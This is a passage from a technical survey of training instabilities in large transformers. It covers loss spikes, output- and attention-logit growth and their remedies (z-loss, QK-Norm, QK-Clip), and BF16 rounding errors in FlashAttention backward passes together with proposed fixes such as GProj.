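Other developers have been more optimistic about early warning signs. *METAGENE-1* (2025), the report on a 7-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, describes tracking the gradient norm and the norms of the output layer and the attention queries, keys and values. It treats a large rise in any of them as a possible sign of instability and a reason to restart early. *MSign* (2026) found that the gradient norm exploded to between 10 and 10 million immediately before each spike in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. Those runs collapsed completely, while half of the spikes in the 375B model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The *MSign*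 and K2-Horizon results may still be consistent, since "immediately before" could fall within the ten steps in which K2-Horizon also reported a rise.

The mechanism in Adam suggests looking for layers where gradients become too small relative to √v during the build-up to a spike, which the overall gradient norm can easily hide. Molybog and colleagues (2023), cited by Bai and colleagues, found that the gradients and second moments of shallow layers can decay almost to zero and then jump when a large gradient arrives. Comparing g² with v in each layer would be a more direct check than the overall norm, but the K2-Horizon analysis did not test it. The 4,000-step warning that Huang and colleagues obtained from weight updates was for a slow failure caused by consistent rounding errors, so it does not show that sudden spikes can be predicted that far ahead.

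Gradients can also guide the design of a network before training starts. *Spike No More* (2023) derived an upper bound on the gradient norms of a transformer's layers and two conditions for limiting them. The weights inside each layer should start small, and the embeddings should have a standard deviation close to 1, so that the residual stream is large compared with what each layer adds to it. Models that met both conditions avoided spikes and tolerated higher learning rates. The small early-layer activations in OLMo 7B 0724, described above, would conflict with the second condition.

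### A spike that did not recover

Some jumps in the loss are permanent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes such jumps in the training of MIST, a family of models that read molecules written as strings of characters and learn to fill in hidden characters. Training could continue after a jump, but the model would never converge, so an undetected jump would waste the rest of the run.

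Wadell and colleagues compared the largest eigenvalue of each weight matrix, a measure of its strongest direction, before and after a jump in the loss. In the feed-forward layers, these values varied from layer to layer before the jump and were nearly the same immediately after it, although their typical size barely changed. The values for the query, key and value matrices kept their usual variation. A monitor that tracked only the average size would have missed the difference. Because the change came after the jump, it helps locate the damage but gives no advance warning.

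They also tested many possible causes. The steps occurred on three types of GPU and with different tokenizers and data orders. Switching from BF16 to FP32 made no difference, whereas the failure that Chen and colleagues produced occurred only in BF16. More weight decay only delayed the steps, and a much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss. Models with fewer than ten layers never had them.

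Lowering β₂ and moving the normalization ahead of each layer's computation together solved the problem. MIST used LAMB, an optimizer related to Adam that also keeps a running average of squared gradients, so the benefit of a lower β₂ fits the mechanism that Bai and colleagues describe. However, Wadell and colleagues did not measure the preconditioned curvature, and they suspected that the feed-forward matrices themselves had degraded.

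### Whether a recovered spike leaves damage

Developers generally distinguish spikes by their width. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, and wide spikes, which can push benchmark scores nearly to the level of random guessing. When Ling's training system detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the skipped text to a later batch. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate. K2-V2's developers also tolerated narrow spikes, but they rolled back wide ones because they had seen them sometimes hurt benchmark scores. *K2-V2* gives no figures for this effect.

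The developers of the 375B K2-Horizon model used a rollback to get past a wide loss spike. Starting at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above normal at step 84,547, when the developers abandoned the branch. They resumed from about 2,500 steps earlier, and the new branch passed the same point without trouble.

The most direct check of narrow spikes comes from *BioMatrix* (2026), which presents a model of biological sequences and text. *BioMatrix* compared validation loss at checkpoints before and after every prominent spike and found no meaningful harm. But validation loss can stay the same while many individual predictions change, as the first section explained. The comparison also lacked a copy of the model trained on the same data without the spike, so it could not detect a small loss of progress.

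*Pangu Ultra* compares two 13-billion-parameter models, one that had loss spikes and one that did not, and the spike-free model scored better. But the two models also had different arrangements of normalization layers, which could affect quality with or without spikes.

Across training methods, fewer loss spikes do not reliably mean a better model. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of training a network's output layer, using five random seeds for each, and scored how much the training loss spiked. At 404 million parameters, the method with the lowest spike score, 0.056, had the worst average final loss, 4.86, although its results varied widely between seeds. The method with the highest spike score, 0.106, finished at 3.21, close to the best result of 3.18. Time-bomb spikes may explain part of this, since they don't have to look like sharp jumps.

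A spike can accompany better results. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that higher learning rates caused larger spikes at the start of fine-tuning but led to a lower final loss. This leaves open whether the spike itself does harm. In a small transformer trained on 1,800 examples, Bai and colleagues found that the loss on unseen examples fell sharply after some spikes, when the model had been overfitting, but stopped improving after others, even though the training loss kept falling as usual. The preconditioned curvature had crossed the same threshold in every case, so it could not be used to distinguish helpful spikes from harmful ones.

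A cleaner test would be to copy a run just before a spike, let one copy spike and steer the other around it, then train both to the end on the same data. Rollbacks already create such pairs, but developers normally abandon the branch that spiked. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an earlier 65-billion-parameter model in the K2 series, describes two large spikes. After each one, the developers let training continue for a few steps before restarting, and they released those checkpoints for others to study.

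Any such test would need benchmark results from several checkpoints, because scores can drop without a loss spike. During later training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15, with nothing unusual in the loss. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had risen above their levels before the drop.

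## Growth of attention scores and output logits

The inputs to softmax, in both a transformer's attention and its output layer, can grow for most of a training run while the loss falls. Output logits tend to shift by about the same amount, which has no effect until rounding errors become large. In attention, the differences between logits grow, which changes how much a token copies from each earlier position.

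### Why output logits drift

Write eᵢ for the output layer's vector for token i and h for the final state, so that the token's logit is eᵢ·h. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability of token i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ is:

- ∂L/∂eᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h

The pᵢ add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so these gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average output vector, μ, unchanged, but Adam changes it because it divides each gradient by its own √v.

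Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and h is the single number 1. If the first token comes next, the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to zero. Let √v be 0.5 for the first token, which is common, and 0.1 for the other two, which are rare. Without momentum, Adam's steps are proportional to −1, 3 and 2. These add up to 4, so μ moves.

In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced the drift of the mean output embedding, μ, to Adam's second moment, v. Tokens differ greatly in frequency, so v differs systematically between them and the small shifts in μ can accumulate. Stollenwerk and colleagues then connected this drift to the logits. The average logit equals μ·h, where h is the final hidden state, so it can grow as μ moves away from zero.

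In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, this growth does not change what the network learns. Subtracting the mean output vector μ from every output vector shifts all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The gradients of the output vectors also stay the same, because they depend only on the probabilities p, the targets y and the hidden state h. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network is the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)eᵢ. Subtracting μ changes it by μ times the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ), which is zero because p and y each sum to 1.

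### How rounding turns drift into failure

In the first section's example, BF16 rounding erased a difference of 0.5 between logits near 128. As logits drift further from zero, rounding erases larger differences, because the gap between neighboring BF16 numbers widens from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of logits 0 and 1, whose probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. If both logits drift down by 1,025, BF16 rounds them to −1,024, and both probabilities become 0.5. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, but this subtraction cannot restore a difference that rounding has erased.

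The danger therefore depends on the ratio of the average logit's size to the spread between logits. Rounding error, measured as a fraction of the spread, rose with this ratio at every learning rate and in both BF16 settings that Chen and colleagues tried.

To test whether rounding causes time-bomb spikes, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 570 tokens per parameter, and varied only the precision of the output layer. "BF16 mixed," the usual setting in large runs, keeps the weights in FP32 and converts them to BF16 for each computation. "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights and optimizer state in BF16. They counted a run as a time bomb if its loss was at least 0.01 above its best value so far in three consecutive evaluations during the second half of training. The table shows how many of the five runs, each with a different random seed, failed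 at each peak learning rate. A dash means there is no result.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 true | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

At a rate of 0.1, the BF16 true runs failed before the BF16 mixed runs did. During training, Chen and colleagues repeatedly recomputed the BF16 logits in FP32 from the same final states. The difference between the BF16 and FP32 logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

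Comparing BF16 mixed with FP32 gives the cleanest evidence that coarse rounding in the output layer causes these failures, since the logits grew in both. BF16 true is a less clean comparison because it adds rounding errors in the stored weights and optimizer state.

When a model is very confident, standard softmax code can round the gradient of the correct token's logit to zero, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a version by Barron and colleagues (2026) that corrects this. All five BF16 true runs still failed, but later. None of the five BF16 mixed runs failed before training ended, even though their logits and rounding errors kept growing. A large rounding error in the logits can therefore persist for a long time without a failure, and errors in the gradients seem to affect when the failure occurs.

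Short test runs can miss the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained the 28-million-parameter model on 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before the logits grew severely. The 404-million-parameter runs described earlier covered seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The logits grew much more at the higher rates, and several of those runs became time bombs.

### Sudden spikes in the output layer

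Output logits can also cause fast spikes that recover. Chen and colleagues produced these in models whose RMSNorm layers lacked the usual learned scaling factors. Adding the factors removed the fast spikes in all five pairs of runs with matching seeds and greatly reduced logit growth. Time bombs still occurred in models that had the factors.

At the peak of one fast spike, the worst prediction in the validation text came after the word piece "Command," where the correct next piece was "ery," as in "Commandery." The model gave the unrelated piece "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss at that position was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7. One loss of 610 in a batch of 262,144 tokens would raise the average by 0.002, so the average spikes only when many tokens have high losses at once.

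Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only delayed the next spike. As in PaLM, the spikes came from the network and its optimizer as well as the text.

### Keeping output logits small

The most common remedy is z-loss, which the developers of PaLM introduced. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

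- λ(log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all logits and λ is usually 0.0001

Adding a constant to every logit adds the same constant to log Z, so z-loss penalizes drift that the ordinary loss ignores. In the eleven-token example from the first section, adding 128 to every logit raises the penalty from 0.0006 to 1.7. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that z-loss does not stop a single logit from falling without limit, because a very negative logit contributes almost nothing to Z. It also does not keep the average logit at zero.

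μ-centering subtracts the mean output vector, μ, from every output vector after each training step. This keeps the average logit at zero without changing any probability. A softer version, μ-loss, adds λ(μ·μ) to the training loss. Google's Gemma 2 models instead use soft-capping, which replaces each logit l with 30·tanh(l/30) so that it stays between −30 and 30.

Chen and colleagues prevented the drift by training the output layer with momentum SGD (gradient descent with a running average of the gradients) and the rest of the model with AdamW. Momentum SGD does not divide by √v, so the updates still add up to zero. It also lacks the boost that Adam gives to rare tokens, so most output vectors learn slowly. Raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 compensates, because it multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by 100 instead of 10.

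Z-loss, μ-centering and momentum SGD each prevented time bombs in all five seeds of the 28-million-parameter models trained with BF16 mixed precision, and each kept the rounding error small. Computing the output layer in FP32 also works, but it makes one of the model's largest matrix multiplications much slower.

The remedies differ more at extreme learning rates. In 404-million-parameter models without learned normalization factors, all three remedies reached a loss between 3.16 and 3.19 at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.3, momentum SGD still reached 3.17, while z-loss ended at 6.6, μ-centering at 7.1 and plain AdamW at 28.2. μ-centering holds the average logit at zero, so some instability other than drift of the average must have contributed to its failure.

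Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at learning rates up to 0.3. Some runs with z-loss diverged, but they found no significant instability with μ-centering, μ-loss or soft-capping. Chen and colleagues' models lacked normalization factors, which made them more prone to spikes. This may explain why μ-centering did worse in those models.

Momentum SGD also has drawbacks. Under BF16 true, it finished with a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies, apparently because it learned more slowly. Its largest test was a single run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

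All of this evidence comes from small models, mostly at high learning rates. Every BF16 run failed at a rate of 0.1, which is more than 600 times the peak rate of K2-V2. Weight decay delays the failure, and the time-bomb runs had none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models under ordinary settings. Even so, Marin, an open project training a 535-billion-parameter model, includes z-loss in its recipe to guard against the problem, and Chen and colleagues report that removing it substantially worsened results in Marin's smaller tests.

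### How attention scores sharpen

An attention head scores an earlier position by the dot product q·k/√d, where q is the current token's query, k is the earlier token's key and d is the number of entries in each. These scores are called attention logits. If two positions score 1 and 0, they receive 73% and 27% of the attention. If every weight in the query and key matrices then triples, the scores become 9 and 0, and the first position receives 99.99%. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives the general rule that, for weights of a fixed shape, attention sharpens as the product of the query and key norms grows.

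The usual measure of sharpness is entropy, −Σ a log a, where a is each position's share of attention. In the example, entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.001. A fall toward zero is called entropy collapse, and it can slow learning. With two positions, the gradient that passes through softmax is proportional to a(1 − a), which falls from 0.20 to 0.0001 in the example, so training can barely correct a head that attends almost entirely to the wrong position.

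Unlike output-logit drift, sharpening changes what the network computes. The global metrics can still miss it, because it often affects only a few heads.

*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai et al., 2023) proves a lower bound on attention entropy that depends on the spectral norm of the product of the key and query matrices. It also reports that entropy collapse and unstable training "appear in tandem." Its proposed method, σReparam, uses the spectral norm to control the scale of the weights. Because σReparam changes more than the entropy, a stable run with it would not by itself prove that low entropy causes instability.

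*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) found that low attention entropy alone is a poor warning sign of a crash, because entropy also fell almost to zero in some successful runs. In the runs that crashed, a few singular values of the product of the query and key matrices dominated the rest, while in successful runs the values stayed fairly even. This pattern separates harmless entropy collapse from dangerous collapse better than entropy does, but this comparison does not show whether their dominance caused the crashes.

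### Query-key normalization

Dehghani and colleagues (2023) encountered extremely large attention logits while scaling an image model to 22 billion parameters. They addressed this with query-key normalization (QK-Norm), an idea that Henry and colleagues had published in 2020. It normalizes every query and key before the dot product, so growth in the query and key matrices no longer increases the logits.

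*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses QK normalization without learned factors, which divides each query and key vector in a head by its own root mean square. Each vector then has length at most √d, where d is the head dimension, so no score can exceed √d (11.3 for d = 128). Versions with learned factors have no fixed limit, because the factors can grow.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced attention-logit growth in small models at high learning rates and recommended QK-Norm to counter it. Chen and colleagues used QK-Norm in all of their runs, so their time bombs occurred in models that already had this protection for attention.

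Some models normalize all heads of a layer together, which limits attention scores much less tightly than normalizing each head separately. If a layer has 32 heads and one head's query and key contain nearly all of the layer's total magnitude, that head's scores can be 32 times the limit under separate normalization, or about 360 for d = 128. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) describes how the scores of heads with less than their share of the total shrink.

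*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this weakness in a language model with the configuration of OLMo 3 7B, which normalizes all heads together. Attention logits kept growing as a few heads developed much larger queries and keys than the rest, and the overall gradient norm eventually began to spike. Normalizing each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, consistently stopped the growth.

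### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes another remedy, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used in a model with about one trillion parameters. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to the K2 models described above.) The developers chose the Muon optimizer because models trained with it learned more from each token than with AdamW, but Muon also made attention logits explode more often. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit quickly exceeded 1,000. The developers note that logits this large usually lead to instability, including loss spikes and occasional divergence.

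QK-Norm did not suit Kimi K2's attention design, called multi-head latent attention, which does not compute the full keys when the finished model runs. Soft-capping the attention logits was also inadequate, because the dot products can keep growing beneath the cap. QK-Clip shrinks the weights instead. After each optimizer step, it works as follows:

1. For each head, take the largest attention logit in the batch, S, which the network has already computed.
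2. If S is above a threshold τ, set γ = τ/S. Otherwise, leave the head alone.
3. Multiply the head's query and key weights by √γ.

With τ = 100 and S = 400, γ is 0.25, so QK-Clip halves both the query and key weights, and the same inputs would give a largest logit of 100. In latent attention, the heads share the part of the key that encodes position. QK-Clip leaves this part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by γ instead of √γ, so that clipping one head does not affect the others.

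In the full training run, the largest logit rose quickly to the threshold of 100 and settled into a lower range after about 30% of the steps. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and none needed it after that. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

There was no matching run of that size without QK-Clip, so the smooth loss curve does not prove that clipping prevented spikes. The developers tested for side effects on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, using a strict threshold of 30. The loss was almost the same with and without clipping, and benchmark scores did not decline significantly.

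The developers also offer a hypothesis for why Muon is more prone to the problem. An Adam update usually has a few dominant directions, whereas a Muon update is equally strong in all of them. Part of a Muon update may therefore be more likely to line up with a direction already present in the weights, and that direction's singular value would then grow with each step. Attention multiplies the query and key matrices together, so growth in one compounds growth in the other. In Moonlight, an earlier model with 16 billion parameters, Muon produced more even singular values than Adam, but this supports only the first part of the explanation.

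### Whether large attention logits cause failure

Comparing training runs with and without clipping comes closest to showing what causes the instability. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a self-driving system whose image model uses QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000. The loss spiked during training without QK-Clip but not with it. Together with the NCP-ArchPreview result, this is good evidence that growing attention logits can destabilize a run, although each comparison covers only one model design.

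Bounding the attention logits does not remove every instability. *Musec* (2026) tested Kimi K2's combination of Muon and QK-Clip on small language models at learning rates up to 0.8. At 0.8, two of the three model sizes failed to converge, and the third finished with a much worse loss than under Musec's own method. At 0.2, QK-Clip improved on plain Muon, but the loss still oscillated.

A large logit can also be normal. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured attention logits of about 4,800 in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 26 to 28 heads above Kimi K2's threshold of 100. In these heads, constant terms added to the queries and keys direct attention to a token with little content. During further training, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its starting value under three optimizers, and QK-Clip was unnecessary.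 An alarm set at 100 would have flagged these stable heads as faults, so sustained growth is a better sign of trouble than size.

Logits that are stable but large can make a model sensitive to lower precision. The DriveZero developers converted their image model from FP32 to FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16. With QK-Norm, the largest logit was 5,125 and the outputs changed by 0.032 on average, compared with 995 and 0.004 with QK-Clip. The two versions came from separate training runs, so the logits may not explain the whole difference.

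Growing attention logits can also be a symptom of another fault, such as rounding errors in the code that computes attention. Clipping the logits would then limit their size without fixing that fault.

### Kimi K3 and other models of 2026

QK-Clip is also used outside Moonshot. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another language model trained with Muon, describes applying it every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 in the main stage of training and 200 in a later stage with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The check adds almost no overhead because the attention code already tracks the largest score in each row.

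Moonshot changed both the optimizer and the attention layers in its next major model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026), the model's optimizer is Per-Head Muon, which updates each attention head independently. Ordinary Muon processes the weights of all heads as one matrix. The NCP-ArchPreview developers say this coupling, together with normalization across the whole layer, lets a few heads dominate. Per-Head Muon could therefore reduce logit growth at its source, but Kimi presents it as a way to make learning more adaptive and does not link it to logit growth.

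Most of Kimi K3's layers also avoid the problem in its usual form. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of applying softmax to scores for all earlier positions. The other 24 layers use latent attention with an added gate on the output. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot changed the attention again in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026.

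## Rounding errors that build up in attention weights

Attention logits can grow because the code that computes attention returns wrong gradients. Researchers have traced two failed training runs to this cause. In both, the attention outputs were almost exactly right, so the fault was hard to see in the forward pass.

### Why the backward pass needs one number per token

For a text of 4,096 tokens, the scores of one attention head fill a table with nearly 17 million entries, and moving such tables through a GPU's main memory is slow. FlashAttention avoids storing the table. It reads the keys and values in blocks, keeps a running maximum and a running sum of exponentials for each token, and corrects its partial results as each block arrives. In exact arithmetic, the output matches that of ordinary attention. *FlashAttention* (2022) shows that the extra memory grows in proportion to the length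 of the text instead of the square of the length.

The backward pass, which computes the gradients, works out the scores again block by block. It also needs one quantity that depends on all of a token's earlier positions at once. Let pⱼ be the share of attention that the token gives to position j, and let vⱼ be that position's value vector, the content that attention copies. The head's output is o = Σpⱼvⱼ. If u is the gradient of the loss with respect to o, the gradient with respect to score j is:

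- gⱼ = pⱼ(u·vⱼ − δ), where δ = Σpⱼ(u·vⱼ)

The term u·vⱼ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the output contained more of vⱼ, and δ is the average of these rates, weighted by attention. This average equals u·o, and the forward pass has already saved the output o, so *FlashAttention-2* (2023) computes δ with a single dot product instead of an extra pass over all the blocks. It stores one number per token in each head. Any error in the saved output carries into δ and then into every score gradient for that token.

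### A loss explosion in GPT-2

For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, an open-source program for training GPT-2 models, had reported that runs using BF16 and FlashAttention collapsed after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the collapse in a model with 12 layers. They recorded the batches from a failing run, so that every later test used the same text in the same order. Then they changed one part of the computation at a time, using a measure called spectral alignment to spot failing versions early:

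1. Processing the whole text as a single block did not help, so the division into blocks was not the cause.
2. The spectral norm of the attention weights jumped in the second layer. Using FlashAttention in that layer alone reproduced the collapse, and using ordinary attention in that layer alone prevented it.
3. Computing δ as Σpⱼ(u·vⱼ) instead of u·o prevented the collapse.
4. Computing the output o in FP32, with everything else unchanged, also prevented it.
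5. Six of the layer's twelve heads had query matrices with unusually large spectral norms. Computing the outputs of just these six in FP32 was enough.

The run was repeatable and each test changed very little, so the results are strong evidence that rounding errors in the output caused the collapse. But rounding errors are tiny and usually cancel.

Suppose δ is too large by e for one token. Let x be the token's input vector, d the number of entries in a key, and k̄ = Σpⱼkⱼ the average key, weighted by attention. The gradient of the query matrix is then wrong by:

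- −(e/√d) k̄xᵀ

The product k̄xᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The total error is a sum of these matrices, one per token, each multiplied by its own e. Most of the sum would cancel if the matrices differed or the e's had mixed signs. In the failing head, the matrices were nearly identical across tokens and training steps, and the running total of the e's stayed positive from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the collapse. The error therefore pushed the query weights in the same direction at each step. This consistent error, which Huang and colleagues later distinguished from scattered error, raised the spectral norm until the loss exploded.

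### Why the errors had the same sign

The bias arose when two or more positions tied for the highest score. FlashAttention subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so each tied position gets a weight of exactly 1 before the final division, and its value enters the sum unchanged. When two such values have the same sign and similar sizes, their sum can need one more binary digit than BF16 has. If that digit is 0, rounding doesn't change the sum, but if it is 1, the sum is exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers.

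The standard rule rounds a value exactly halfway between two representable numbers to the one whose last digit is even, so it rounds up about as often as down. But attention also adds small contributions from all the other positions. If these have the same sign as the two large values, they push the sum just past halfway, and it always rounds away from zero.

In one addition that Qiu and Yao work through, the sum is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and the midpoint between them is −4.703125. The sum is only 0.0009 past the midpoint, but it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. A sum exactly at the midpoint would have rounded to −4.6875.

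In some coordinates, the value vectors were mostly negative, which made the outputs too negative. The gradient u was also negative in those coordinates, so multiplying it by the output error gave a positive error in δ.

### The fix and the doubts about it

Qiu and Yao changed the number that FlashAttention subtracts when scores tie. If the highest score r is positive, their version subtracts 2r instead of r, and if r is negative, it subtracts nothing. This shift doesn't change the softmax output in exact arithmetic, but tied positions no longer have weights of exactly 1. With this change, the model trained for 600,000 steps without collapsing, under both AdamW and Muon. A larger GPT-2 model trained for 100,000 steps.

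In *Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors*, Su Jianlin (2025) noted a close match with the training of Kimi K2, where similar problems appeared in layers 2 to 4. But Su added that the theory does not explain why only certain layers fail, or why attention logits are more likely to explode with Muon than with Adam.

Su's deeper objection is that the bias may appear only after a model has begun to fail. The bias requires attention to concentrate on a few tokens, but in a small model that was training normally, Su found that the top position received less than 20% of the attention on average. If strong concentration is a sign that a model is already failing, the fix would improve the metrics without solving the underlying problem. Qiu and Yao found that ties became more frequent before the loss exploded, which fits both Su's explanation and theirs. Their experiments establish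 that the rounding error was necessary for the explosion, but not what made attention so concentrated.

They also found tied scores and nearly identical rank-one matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, but caution that this does not mean the model would fail in BF16 training.

### A slower failure in FlashAttention-3

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that developed much more slowly in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a later version of the same method, and compared it with an otherwise identical run that computed attention in FP32. The FlashAttention-3 run looked normal for 25 billion tokens. Then its gradient norm grew from about 0.4 to more than 400. Its final loss was 1.87 nats (natural-log units), compared with 1.67 for the FP32 run. The computation never produced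 NaN, the marker for an invalid number, so a check for invalid values would not have stopped the run.

The anomaly was present while the run still looked normal. At 23.1 billion tokens, the gradient norm was 0.36, the same as in the FP32 run, and the loss was only 0.011 higher. But the typical attention score in layers 5 and 11, counting from 0, was already above 5,000. In the FP32 run, it was about 7 even at 33.6 billion tokens.

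To find out whether the large gradient was real, Chen, Dong and colleagues froze the failing model at 33.6 billion tokens and ran eight documents through it. They recomputed the backward pass of attention in FP32 in just those two layers, which left the loss and every attention output bit-for-bit identical. The median gradient norm of the whole model fell from 5,354 to 18, so almost all of the gradient had been numerical error from those two layers. At 27.3 billion tokens, when the norm recorded during training had not yet passed 10, the same test lowered the median norm from 37 to 2.3.

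Most of this error came through δ, as in GPT-2. Correcting only the saved output used in the backward pass lowered the norm from 5,354 to 20. The error originated in the forward pass, where FlashAttention-3 scales each score and subtracts the maximum in a single rounded operation, so the highest score does not always become exactly zero. Developers had known about this since 2024 but had treated it as a problem only for extreme inputs. FlashAttention-2 has a correction that is off by default, and FlashAttention-3 has none.

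A small error in the output can cause a far larger one in the gradient. For one document, the output of layer 11 was wrong by 0.2%, while the error in the query gradient was 101 times the size of the gradient itself. Nearly every token in that layer gave almost all its attention to one position. For that position, u·vⱼ and δ are almost equal, and the true gradient depends on their small difference. Even a small relative error in δ can be much larger than that difference.

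### Stable training with wrong gradients

The obvious repair is a one-line change that subtracts the maximum before scaling. It seemed to solve the problem by two measures. In a new run, the gradient norm stayed low to the end, and the loss finished at 1.679, 0.014 above the FP32 run.

Chen, Dong and colleagues compared different versions of the code on the same eight sets of attention inputs, which they had saved from the two affected layers of the original run. With the repair, the gradients were still badly wrong, with a median error of 219% for the query gradients and 13% for the key gradients.

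The error affected the weights too. At 33.6 billion tokens, the repaired run had typical scores of about 39,000 in layer 5 and 49,000 in layer 11, and a third layer had passed 1,000. Without the FP32 run for comparison, no one would have suspected this from the loss or the gradient norm. A stable run is therefore weak evidence that its gradients are correct.

### The zero-sum rule

The remaining error comes from breaking a rule that the exact score gradients obey. Because the attention shares pⱼ add up to 1, the gradients add up to zero:

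- Σgⱼ = Σpⱼ(u·vⱼ) − δΣpⱼ = δ − δ = 0

The gradient of the query is Σgⱼkⱼ/√d. Adding the same vector b to every key changes it by bΣgⱼ/√d, which is zero because the shift adds the same amount to all of the token's scores and softmax ignores it. The query gradient therefore depends on how the keys differ from one another, not on their mean. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes the same property for bias terms, the constants that some models add to every key.

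FlashAttention-3 rounds each gⱼ to BF16 before multiplying it by its key, and the rounded values may not add up to zero. If they add up to ρ, the query gradient gains an error of ρk̄/√d, on top of ordinary rounding error. Chen, Dong and colleagues call this error the leak. It arises after the forward pass, so fixing the forward pass cannot remove it.

They demonstrate the leak with four keys that share the same large first coordinate: (65,536, 0), (65,536, 1), (65,536, 2) and (65,536, 3). The query is zero, so each key gets a quarter of the attention, and the factor 1/√d is 1/8. They choose the values so that the exact score gradients, with η = 3/1,024, are:

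- g = (1 + η, −1, −η, 0)

These add up to zero, so the first coordinate of the query gradient is exactly zero. The second coordinate is about −0.126. But BF16 numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so 1 + η rounds to 1, while the other three entries are stored exactly. The sum is now −η, and the first coordinate becomes:

- (1/8) × 65,536 × (−3/1,024) = −24

The error is about 190 times as large as the whole true gradient, even though the forward pass in this example is exact.

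Keys this large are artificial, but the relation between key size and error holds generally. With two keys, the leak can be as large as the true gradient once the average key is about 128 times as long as the distance between the keys. Sharp attention increases the relative error in the actual code, because the true gradient shrinks while part of the rounding error does not. In the failing run, large keys and sharp attention both developed late in training.

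Ordinary tests can miss such an error because developers usually check attention code on random inputs with moderate values. Across 58 artificial cases, the median error of the query gradient was 0.26% for both FlashAttention-3 and the partly repaired version, but the largest error was about 4,800%.

### Restoring the zero sum

GProj, short for gauge projection, is the full correction that Chen, Dong and colleagues propose. It keeps the repaired forward pass and restores the zero sum after rounding. Let tⱼ be the rounded score gradients, with sum ρ, and let rⱼ be the attention shares as BF16 stores them, with sum m. GProj replaces each tⱼ with:

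- tⱼ − (ρ/m)rⱼ

These values sum to ρ − (ρ/m)m, which is zero. Dividing by m is necessary because the rounded shares may not add up to exactly 1. In the four-key example, each rⱼ is 1/4 and ρ is −η, so GProj adds η/4 to every entry. The first coordinate of the query gradient returns to exactly zero, and the second is within 0.6% of its true value.

The query correction fits into the existing backward pass, but the key correction needs a second pass because ρ is known only after a token has been compared with all the keys. On the saved inputs, GProj reduced the median error from 219% to 0.34% for the query gradients and from 13% to 0.37% for the key gradients, about the same as FP32 attention.

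The table compares five runs that differ only in how they compute attention.

| Attention code | Final loss | Final gradient norm | Typical score at 33.6B tokens, layers 5 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 30.7 | 12,843 and 51,057 |
| Key smoothing | 1.903 | 233.4 | 10,905 and 17,272 |
| Forward repair only | 1.679 | 0.11 | 39,205 and 49,158 |
| GProj | 1.665 | 0.09 | 8 and 7 |
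| FP32 attention | 1.665 | 0.10 | 7 and 7 |

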